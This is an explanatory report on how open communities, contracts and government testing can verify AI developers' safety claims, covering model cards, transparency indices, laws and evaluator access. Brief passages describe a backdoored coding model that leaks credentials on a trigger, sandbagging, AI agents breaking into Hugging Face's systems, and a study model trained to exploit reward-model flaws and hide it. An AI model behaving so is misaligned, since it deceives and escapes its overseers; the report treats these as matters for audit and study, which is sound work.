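# Who can check AI safety claims: open communities, private contracts and government testing

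## Safety claims and the three ways of supporting them

Companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models usually publish a report with each new model, called a system card or model card, on the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. These reports contain safety claims. A safety claim is a statement by a developer, a client or a government that an AI system does not pose a particular danger, or that a safeguard on it works. The dangers are mostly help with cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control, which means that the operators can no longer steer a system or shut it down. Checking such a claim requires testing the system, so it depends on who has access and on what terms. Some people download a model and test it at home, some work under a contract with the developer, and some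 work for a government.

### Three claims

In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Retraining can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, so OpenAI's researchers retrained it themselves first. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how they trained gpt-oss further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises. They call this malicious fine-tuning. The retrained model still fell short of o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service, which the company had already placed below its own "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI therefore claims that the release adds no substantial danger, even if someone tries to use the model for harm.

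Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* places a version of the Muse Spark model with stronger reasoning at "moderate or lower risk". Meta, the owner of Facebook, kept this model on its own servers, and the rating applies to the model as used inside Meta AI, the company's assistant, with the assistant's safeguards. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta would publish a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, for download, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). A downloaded copy comes without the assistant's safeguards, so any reduction in risk they provide would be lost.

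Governments make safety claims too. In November 2024 the British and American government testing institutes reported that they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its public release, a practice called pre-deployment testing. They published results in that case. But a government that says it tested a model is making a claim about its own conduct, and it can do so without publishing any results or having set a standard the model had to meet.

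OpenAI's claim is a comparison, as many safety claims are. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, uses the term marginal risk for the danger that a release adds beyond some baseline, such as what people can already find with a search engine. Bateman, Baer and colleagues concede that how to choose the baseline is an unsettled research question. A checker therefore has to ask what the baseline is before running any tests.

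"Safety framework" can mean either a developer's written policy on dangerous capabilities and safeguards or a software toolkit for testing and guarding models. Meta's policy is called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) applies it and concludes that safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels for release in Meta AI". Meta wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a toolkit, Model Risk Bench, which the chip company NVIDIA developed with Microsoft and other partners and which anyone can download from the code-sharing site GitHub. A sceptic can run a toolkit and may get a different result from the developer's, but can only read a written policy and ask whether the company followed it.

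### Open-weight and fully open models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for download, and closed if the developer keeps them and sells access through an online service. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate versions. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thinks only models of roughly this kind should be called "open". In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he calls open weights on their own "open distribution", because outsiders can run the finished model but can't see what went into it and have to guess why it behaves as it does. Bateman and colleagues point out that even a fully open model is less transparent than open-source software, because nobody can yet work out a model's behaviour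 from its weights the way a programmer can work out a program's behaviour from its code.

A developer's safety claim about an open-weight model, even an honest one, covers only the original file, and anyone can alter the model and pass it on. The security company ProjectDiscovery did this to one of Alibaba's Qwen models with a public dataset and a rented processor. The altered model behaved as a coding assistant until it encountered a trigger, then leaked the project's credentials. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes the case. In it, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is" and advise companies to verify a model's origin by cryptographic signature before testing it.

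Checking a claim about an open-weight model also requires hardware that can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, whether a developer makes a component available, from access, whether a given person can use it. It estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest open-weight models, needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors even in a compressed form, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. Qwen3.8-Max, a newer open-weight model, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Stanford HAI. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill thirty H100s, which would cost $750,000 at the same price. Renting is cheaper for a short test. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

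Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, puts Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk in much the same band as Muse Spark Contemplating's, moderate or lower. Someone with a good gaming computer has white-box access to Glimmer, meaning they can inspect and alter its internals, and can try OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning method on it. The same person has at most black-box access to Muse Spark Contemplating inside Meta AI, where they can send inputs and read outputs with Meta's safeguards in place.

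Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, draw on system safety to turn this sort of complaint into a general critique. System safety is a branch of engineering that treats safety as a feature of a whole system (the brake, the self-driving software, the dashboard alert and the driver) and not of its parts. They distinguish three things that people mean by openness. Properties are the components that a developer releases and the licence on them. Afforded actions are what people can then do with those components (use, study, modify or share them). Desired effects are the goals of openness, such as transparency or autonomy. In their terms, openness fails when the properties don't enable the actions or the actions don't produce the effects.

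Their example is invented. An organisation publishes the weights, code and training data of a language model for a minority dialect, with documentation and a licence that permits everything. On paper that is about as open as a model gets. They draw five lessons from the ways in which it could still fail:

- The speakers may lack the money or the technical knowledge to adapt the model, so one has to judge openness in the setting where people will use it.
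- Local regulation may restrict them, or the AI community may never discuss anything in their dialect. Looking for a single cause, such as poverty, misses constraints of this kind.
- They may not know that "open source" means they can download the parameters and change them.
- A third party may own the training data and close later versions of it.
- Local institutions may adapt the model at first and then lack the staff to keep it working, so that openness decays over time.

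Most of this argument applies to checking claims about a model as well as to adapting it. It is a conceptual argument from one made-up scenario, so it shows how openness can fail but not how often. The critique is weaker for checking than for autonomy, because a community gains autonomy only if its own members can work with the model, whereas one competent group with enough processors can test a safety claim and publish the result for everyone. Checking therefore depends on whether at least one such group exists, is independent of the developer, and has a reason to look.

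### Who may look, who may speak, who must answer

An open community channel is a place where anyone can read, test, report and contribute, such as a public code repository, an issue tracker or a forum, though testing may require suitable hardware. People can post immediately without permission, even if they are wrong, and hardly anyone is obliged to reply. Muse Glimmer, for example, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose standard text disclaims all warranties, and a repository's maintainer can close an unwelcome report. By custom, testers who find a serious flaw are expected to tell the developer privately and publish after a fix or an agreed delay, which is called coordinated disclosure. People who test a company's online service may also want a safe harbour, a promise that the company won't sue or ban people who test in good faith.

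In an enterprise arrangement, a private contract gives a client or an outside evaluator access, support or information. The people named in it may see far more than the public does. In an embedded assessment, for instance, outside evaluators work inside the developer's own premises and systems. The parties negotiate what the evaluators may say afterwards, and some contracts give the developer a redaction right, which lets it have material removed from the evaluator's report before publication. The other party can hold the developer to account by suing or taking its money elsewhere, but members of the public have no claim under the contract because they aren't party to it.

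A government arrangement is an agreement or contract under which a state body tests or uses a model, often in confidence. Officials can examine the model, sometimes before release, but can disclose only what the agreement and secrecy rules allow. Of the three approaches, this one has the least clear accountability. Under a purely voluntary agreement, a state body can find a serious problem but have no power to stop the release. Governments do have other powers. Stanford HAI reports that the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline.

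These labels apply to individual pieces of work, and one organisation can do all three kinds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes Inspect, a free harness (the software that runs a model through a test, with its prompts, tools, permitted attempts and scoring). The institute also tests unreleased models in confidence. An outsider can run Inspect on Muse Glimmer and still not know what the institute's staff saw when they tested an unreleased model. Even an open tool has an owner who decides what goes into it.

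### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument over who should be able to examine AI models predates the current ones. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Until then, a few university groups had private access to the full model, while everyone else could study only the weaker versions.

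Meta was less restrictive with Llama. In February 2023 it gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week copies were circulating online. In July it released Llama 2 for general download under its own licence. That November the British government set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the US government announced a counterpart, so that they could test models themselves.

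By July 2024 the dispute over open release had eased a little. Bateman and colleagues found no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have, but they called this judgement, which concerned the models of the time, "tentative at best". Chinese developers then closed much of the gap with the strongest systems. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that by December 2025 they seemed to have caught up with their foreign competitors or even passed them. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of Chinese AI as a threat to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out in the summer of 2026, were the most powerful open-weight models up to then. Meta had meanwhile switched to closed models, and partly returned to open ones with Muse Glimmer.

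### Transparency, scrutiny and accountability

Transparency, scrutiny and accountability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency is about what a developer shows, which is what disclosure scores measure. Scrutiny is about who can test a safety claim. Accountability is about who must answer for the claim and what happens if it is false. A policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026 shows how each can exist without the others.

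DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) outlines the tiers. DeepSeek can release a model below the strongest existing open-weight model (L1) once it passes the applicable evaluations. A model that matches or beats that reference (L2) needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier (L3), DeepSeek won't publish its weights without documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines. Anyone can read this rule, but DeepSeek keeps the record of the margin internally, according to 刘 (2026) in a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Readers therefore cannot test whether DeepSeek applied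 the rule correctly.

Suppose DeepSeek publishes a model's weights but nothing about its own tests. DeepSeek promises to test such models without the filters that protect its online service, since downstream users will run them that way. Anyone with the hardware can do the same and find out how much the model helps with a cyberattack, so outsiders can scrutinize the model with almost no transparency from DeepSeek. This scrutiny doesn't bring accountability, because the policy is voluntary and a tester who concludes that DeepSeek chose the wrong tier has no standing to demand a reply.

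A company can hold its teams accountable for safety without letting outsiders see the evidence or use the model. DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee of at least seven people from management, safety, legal, product and other teams. A team must get the committee's approval before publishing the weights of any model at L2 or above. This accountability is limited, since the members judge their own employer's product (outside experts join by invitation) and can't recall weights once they are published. It may still constrain releases. OpenAI also relies on an internal advisory group and a board committee, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. As 刘 remarks, it remains to be seen whether companies will keep to their own rules when they have a financial reason to break them.

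The tiers also differ in how far an outsider could check them. The boundary between L1 and L2 is the strongest open-weight model, so a tester can download both that model and DeepSeek's new one and compare them. This boundary rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model, so "below the strongest open-weight model" can stay true of ever more capable systems. The boundary of L3 depends on closed models, which outsiders mostly reach through a service with its safeguards on. If a model at L3 lacks the required margin, DeepSeek keeps its weights, and outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how dangerous it was.

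## Reading what has been published

Anyone can read a developer's published documents without permission or hardware, so a check starts with them. For one model, these usually include the system card, a technical report, the announcement, the terms of use, the change log and the company's written safety framework. Companies revise these documents, so it helps to save a dated copy of each and note which version of the model it describes.

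The slow part is going through the publications claim by claim and marking how much evidence comes with each. Evidence is shown if an outsider could repeat the test from what the developer has published, which for a language model means at least the prompts and the code that ran them and scored the answers. It is summarised if the developer names a test and gives a result but leaves out something needed to repeat it. Otherwise the claim is only asserted. For example, if DeepSeek announces that a model has a sufficient margin below its red lines, the claim may be true, but it is only asserted because the company keeps the record of the margin to itself.

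### What thirteen companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades 13 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough and nothing for a partial answer. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

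The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the three editions so far, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. This edition came out in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as current in mid-October 2026.

The Exame headline is about the fall from 58 points in 2024, but part of that fall comes from changes in how the index was compiled. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the team made several of the others stricter. A company used to earn a point for describing capabilities by saying that its language model can do "text generation"; now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the project, reports that 74% of the companies contacted in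 2024 agreed to write their own disclosure reports, against 30% in 2025. The team wrote the missing reports for six companies from public material, and those scored about half as much as the others. Part of the fall also reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

A few of the indicators are more useful than the total for checking a safety claim. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards work, but no company published enough for an outsider to repeat that evaluation.

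No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap matters as much for safety tests as for mathematics exams, because a model trained on the questions in a refusal test will look safer than it is.

### Why open weights don't guarantee a good score

The five companies whose main model was open-weight averaged about 50 points, and the eight closed ones averaged about 35. Because there are so few companies, removing only the top scorer on each side (IBM and Writer) shrinks the gap from about 15 points to about 9. Within the open group, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far better known, average 30.

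Publishing the weights earns one of the 100 points, and the company Writer scored 72 with a closed model. Publishing them also makes a few other facts hard to hide, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and examine its architecture. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each got 75% of the points for basic information about the model, while Google and OpenAI got none. But the weights don't contain a list of training sources, a log of the developer's safety tests, or a record of who uses the model and for what. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on monitoring after release, a group of indicators that covers incident reports, channels for reporting flaws and safe harbour for researchers.

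Wan and colleagues think customers explain some of this. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks and may ask about them before signing. Amazon also sells to businesses but scored only 39, so customers can't be the whole explanation.

### Gaps in the risk sections

The Index has only five indicators on risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower subject in more detail. It grades 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders, on how they report seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental effects, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators.

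A report got 0 for an impact if it contained no evaluation of it, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. A 1 roughly corresponds to "asserted", a 2 to "summarised", and a 3 is close to "shown", though it doesn't require published code.

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison probably makes the outsiders look better than they are, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for each impact in turn. A paper on bias was in the sample because it was about bias, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every impact it left out. The developers' scores are poor even without the comparison. Only about 8% of their reports had anything on data and moderation labour. Their average score on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models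 released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at model developers. One said that evaluations tend to be run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies reported nothing. Developers were evidently able to report emissions in 2022, so the lack of reporting in 2025 looks more like a choice than the result of a technical difficulty.

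Outsiders can fill some of these gaps themselves, for example by testing a released model for bias. But they can't work out what the developer paid its data labellers, or how much electricity the training took, unless the developer supplies the underlying figures. The study graded how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was. It also left out fields such as biosecurity, along with joint reports on them by developers and outside evaluators, so it can't be used to judge claims about weapons or cyberattacks.

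Small developers and hobbyists also publish models, mostly on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, where each model can have its own card. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed about 450,000 of these cards in *RiskRAG*. Only 14% mentioned risks, and the text in 96% of those was copied from a small set of other cards, which leaves roughly 2,500 cards with their own risk statement.

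Copying a risk section can be reasonable, since many of these models are light modifications of a well-known one and inherit its dangers. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that retraining on common, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A copied risk section describes the original model, and the modified one may behave worse. Readers can quickly find the source of the text by searching for a distinctive sentence from the model card.

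### What open-weight developers published about dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss explains how OpenAI retrained the model for a worst-case test and reports the scores. OpenAI also ran the biological tests on other open-weight models, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do but did not substantially advance it. The paper is a good example of summarised evidence, since it gives the method and results, but OpenAI understandably didn't release the retrained versions, and some of its test questions are private.

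DeepSeek and Alibaba published much less about the models they released in the same year. On the Index's five risk indicators, DeepSeek's R1 got one point and Alibaba's Qwen 3 got none. Neither company published risk test results at release. In September 2025, eight months after R1 came out, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on it in *Nature*. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek's acknowledgement in that paper that R1's better reasoning also makes its dangerous answers more practical to carry out if someone gets past its safeguards.

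So in August 2025, a reader could learn something about how much the Chinese models might help someone planning a biological attack from OpenAI, their competitor. OpenAI had a stake in the answer, because the more capable the existing open models looked, the less danger gpt-oss would seem to add.

The problem also existed outside China. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series up to then without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one. The French developer Mistral had published rules for moderating user inputs, but they included no tests of dangerous capabilities. The paper concludes that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its framework or whether the framework works.

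By late 2026 there was more to read, including Meta's risk rating for Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek's promises about testing. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages that summer. According to Tse and colleagues, who cite a post by Z.AI on the social network X, vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through an online service, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Three of the eight contributors to Tse and colleagues' framework work for Z.AI. Their account of the release does not include the results of the safety evaluations.

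The framework recommends that developers do more than that. It recommends publishing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside the weights, and treats testing a model after malicious fine-tuning as necessary before release. It also says that a system card should disclose whether safety monitoring covers a model's full chain of reasoning or only its final answer. Its list of risks omits loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. A checker can use these recommendations as a checklist. Most of the new material from 2026 falls short of them because it consists of ratings, promises and descriptions of procedure. A reader can later hold a company to a promise, but can't use it to judge a model that is already out.

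### What the law makes public

Several governments now require some of these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. With each new model of that size, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

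Only the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. The public can't get these through a records request, but can see an annual summary with the names removed. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to summarise their evidence, but not to publish enough for someone else to repeat a test.

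As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model. It applies from 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives these reports and publishes its own report once a year. Both states can fine companies that don't comply.

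The European Union's AI Act imposes more duties on developers, but fewer of them require publication. Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must publish a summary of the model's training data and have a copyright policy. Developers must also give the EU's AI Office technical documentation on request, including how they tested the model, and provide a separate set of documents to companies that build on it. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

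A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, but must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Wan and colleagues quote another part of the Code, under which signatories are only "encouraged to consider" making their documentation public. Of the five open-weight developers in the Index, only IBM had signed by the end of 2025, so the other four must comply another way.

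A developer doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the documents for other companies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The licence has to let anyone use, change and pass on the model, so a ban on commercial use or a cap on the number of users disqualifies it. The training-data summary and the copyright policy are still compulsory. The exemption ends once a model is classified as having systemic risk.

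Openly licensed weights can thus come with less documentation than a closed model of the same size, presumably because people can examine the model themselves. But examining it reveals little about the developer's own safety tests, which leave no trace in the weights.

It can also be hard to tell from outside whether a given model is exempt. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model of 30 billion parameters that uses all of them on every token would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 56 trillion tokens. Anyone who knows the size of the training data can make this estimate, but only five of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed that size, and only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute itself. The duties can also shift when someone modifies the model. Tse and colleagues explain that a company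 becomes the "provider" of the modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

### Four sentences from a system card

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two closed models from April 2025, has a short passage on training data, which says that OpenAI filters the data to reduce risks. This safety claim matters because removing dangerous material before training appears to be one of the more durable safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist malicious retraining far better than models patched afterwards.

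Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the score sheet behind OpenAI's result in the Index, lists each sentence with a verdict and an invented example of an adequate answer. All four sentences scored zero. OpenAI's disclosure as a whole did better than this passage, earning three of the five points for risks and four of the five for safeguards.

1. OpenAI trained the models on "diverse datasets, including" public information from the internet, information it gets through partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. The word "including" leaves the list open. Text written by other AI models may or may not be part of it. The adequate answer names every method of getting data and rules out the rest. This sentence is asserted.

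2. The company's pipeline includes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". This is the safety claim proper, and it is asserted too. OpenAI gives no measure of rigour, and "potential risks" could mean anything from nerve agents to copyright suits. The adequate answer for this line lists six processing steps in order, among them removing images of child sexual abuse and removing test questions.

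3. OpenAI uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information". Here at least there is a target, so a reader can ask how much personal information the data contained before and after. Without those figures the sentence would be true of a filter that caught a single phone number. Asserted.

4. To help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors, OpenAI uses its Moderation API and safety classifiers. This is the most specific of the four, because it names a tool that outside developers can use. Someone could send the Moderation API harmless and borderline text and see what it flags. That would not reveal which settings OpenAI used on the training data or how much the filter removed, so the claim about the data is still only asserted.

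In the passage, OpenAI says it filtered data from sources it describes only loosely, at least partly with its own moderation tools. None of the four sentences mentions chemical or biological material. To use the passage as evidence that o3 lacks knowledge of such material, a reader would have to ask OpenAI what the filters looked for and how much they removed, and then test what the model knows.

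## Getting access to the model

Suppose someone tests OpenAI's claim about filtered training data by asking o3 how to make a nerve agent, and o3 refuses. The model may never have learned the chemistry, it may have learned the chemistry and then learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. Only the first explanation would support the claim, and an ordinary customer can't tell which one is right.

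*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside evaluator's access into three dimensions. The first is access to the model. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, or a limited way of retraining it. The second dimension is information from the developer about the training data, the deployed set-up, and the developer's own test results and safeguards. The third is the time the evaluator is given.

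Time is the easiest aspect of access to measure. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about one week. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A report that outside experts found no evidence of danger is therefore much weaker after a week of testing than after a month.

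### Access without the weights

The public interface is enough to test claims about how the product behaves in use, such as that an assistant refuses a certain kind of request or treats two groups of users alike. Anyone with an account can test these claims, but only after release and within the service's query limits. Even this access carries some risk for the company. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train cheaper copies of a model on its answers.

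Researcher access programmes mostly make the public interface cheaper. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven companies. OpenAI offered safety researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its programming interface (API), and Anthropic offered $1,000 and sometimes more. The institute found no comparable credits at the other five. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard usage policies still applied, so a researcher trying to get dangerous answers could be breaking the rules. This is one reason testers ask for a safe harbour.

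A model may refuse to answer questions it could answer, so an evaluator testing its capabilities needs a version with fewer safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters around the model or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. If a helpful-only o3 explained the nerve agent correctly, the refusal in ChatGPT came from a safeguard and the data filter had missed something. If it failed, it most likely lacks the knowledge, although the evaluator may have asked badly or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than it could).

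Companies keep these versions for their own staff and a few outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters to attack, with details of how the filters work. The danger is that a dishonest evaluator could use an unguarded model to plan a cyberattack, or that a leaked list of the filters' weak points would help people get past them.

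Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but the customer often sees only a summary of it or nothing. The raw text can help an evaluator tell whether a model can't solve a problem or is deliberately underperforming. It can also show that the model has identified the situation as a test. A few outside evaluators have had access to it in recent tests. The text is only evidence, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. The main risk for the company is that a competitor could train its own model on the reasoning.

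### What the weights add, and what they leave out

A tester with the weights can retrain the model and read and alter its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). They can therefore check claims that a safeguard survives tampering, or that a model stays harmless even when someone is determined to misuse it. OpenAI made the second kind of claim about gpt-oss, and anyone with the hardware can try to refute it.

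Almost nobody outside the company has this access to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues knew of no case, as of January 2026, in which outside evaluators had tried white-box testing on one. The Future of Life Institute lists something close to an exception: Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, the same access as an employee, but the arrangement covered only him. Companies are cautious because anyone who copies the weights has the product. Some grey-box access also reveals information about the model. Outsiders have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities alone.

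Checkers don't need the developer's permission to examine an open-weight model, but the download contains only part of what they may want. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that nobody can centrally monitor the use of an open-weight model. People were downloading the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else has a log of what they do with it. So nobody, including OpenAI, can check a claim that hardly anyone misuses the model. The developer of a closed model at least has usage records, even if it doesn't share them.

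DeepSeek's weights also come without the safeguards around its hosted product, so a test of the weights and a test of its website measure different things. Reporting either test as the other will mislead people.

### Training data and checkpoints

Casper and colleagues also explain why the missing training data makes claims about filtering hard to check. Several studies have found that removing texts on biological risks before training greatly reduces what a model knows about those risks, but one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. The difference is hard to explain because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. Without the data, or at least those figures, an outsider can't tell whether a filter caused a gap in the model's knowledge.

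Fully open models allow more kinds of outside research. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes its Olmo models this way, including the checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside studies that used them. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make a model seem to have improved more than it has. A group at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins checked whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs matched the information they relied on.

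Ai2 is promoting its own approach here, but this level of access seems to have been necessary, at least in the first case. A developer can remove exact copies of test questions from the training data and still leave hundreds of reworded ones, which nobody can reliably find without searching the data. The finding is about Olmo, though, so it gives readers good reason to ask whether Qwen or Claude was trained on reworded test questions but doesn't help them find out.

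Developers of closed models rarely share training data, even with evaluators they have chosen. How a dataset was put together is a trade secret, and the data may include personal information or copyrighted text that the company does not want to discuss. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had told evaluators more than the basics, such as which topics it excluded. They suggest letting evaluators query a dataset under supervision, so that an evaluator could search it for information about nerve agents, for example, without keeping a copy.

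### Internal records and staff

Some safety claims are about the company, such as "we tested this model before release" and "we have no more dangerous model running internally". Prompting the model cannot confirm or refute them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what an auditor might need instead: incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff.

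*Frontier AI Auditing* also gives examples of what an auditor could conclude from audits of different depths. After three weeks with API access, the auditor could report finding no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. After several months with documents and direct evidence, it could report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure. To rule out undisclosed large training runs, it would need continuous access to the company's activities, which the paper describes as very difficult at present.

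Usually only employees see such records. Outsiders may have to settle for an assurance. For example, OpenAI attested to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Companies worry about leaked trade secrets, the staff time that inspections take, and evaluators who work for several competitors and carry know-how from one to the next.

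Working at a developer's offices doesn't guarantee access to the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers and users often come across behaviour that doesn't show up in controlled tests, so internal teams don't see everything either.

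### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested how much difference deeper access makes in practice. They gave a language model the secret aim of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents describing dozens of such flaws, for instance that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. Then they trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

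Four teams had to find out what was wrong with the model without being told its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and they found the objective using methods that included searching the data and looking for recognisable concepts in the model's activations. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

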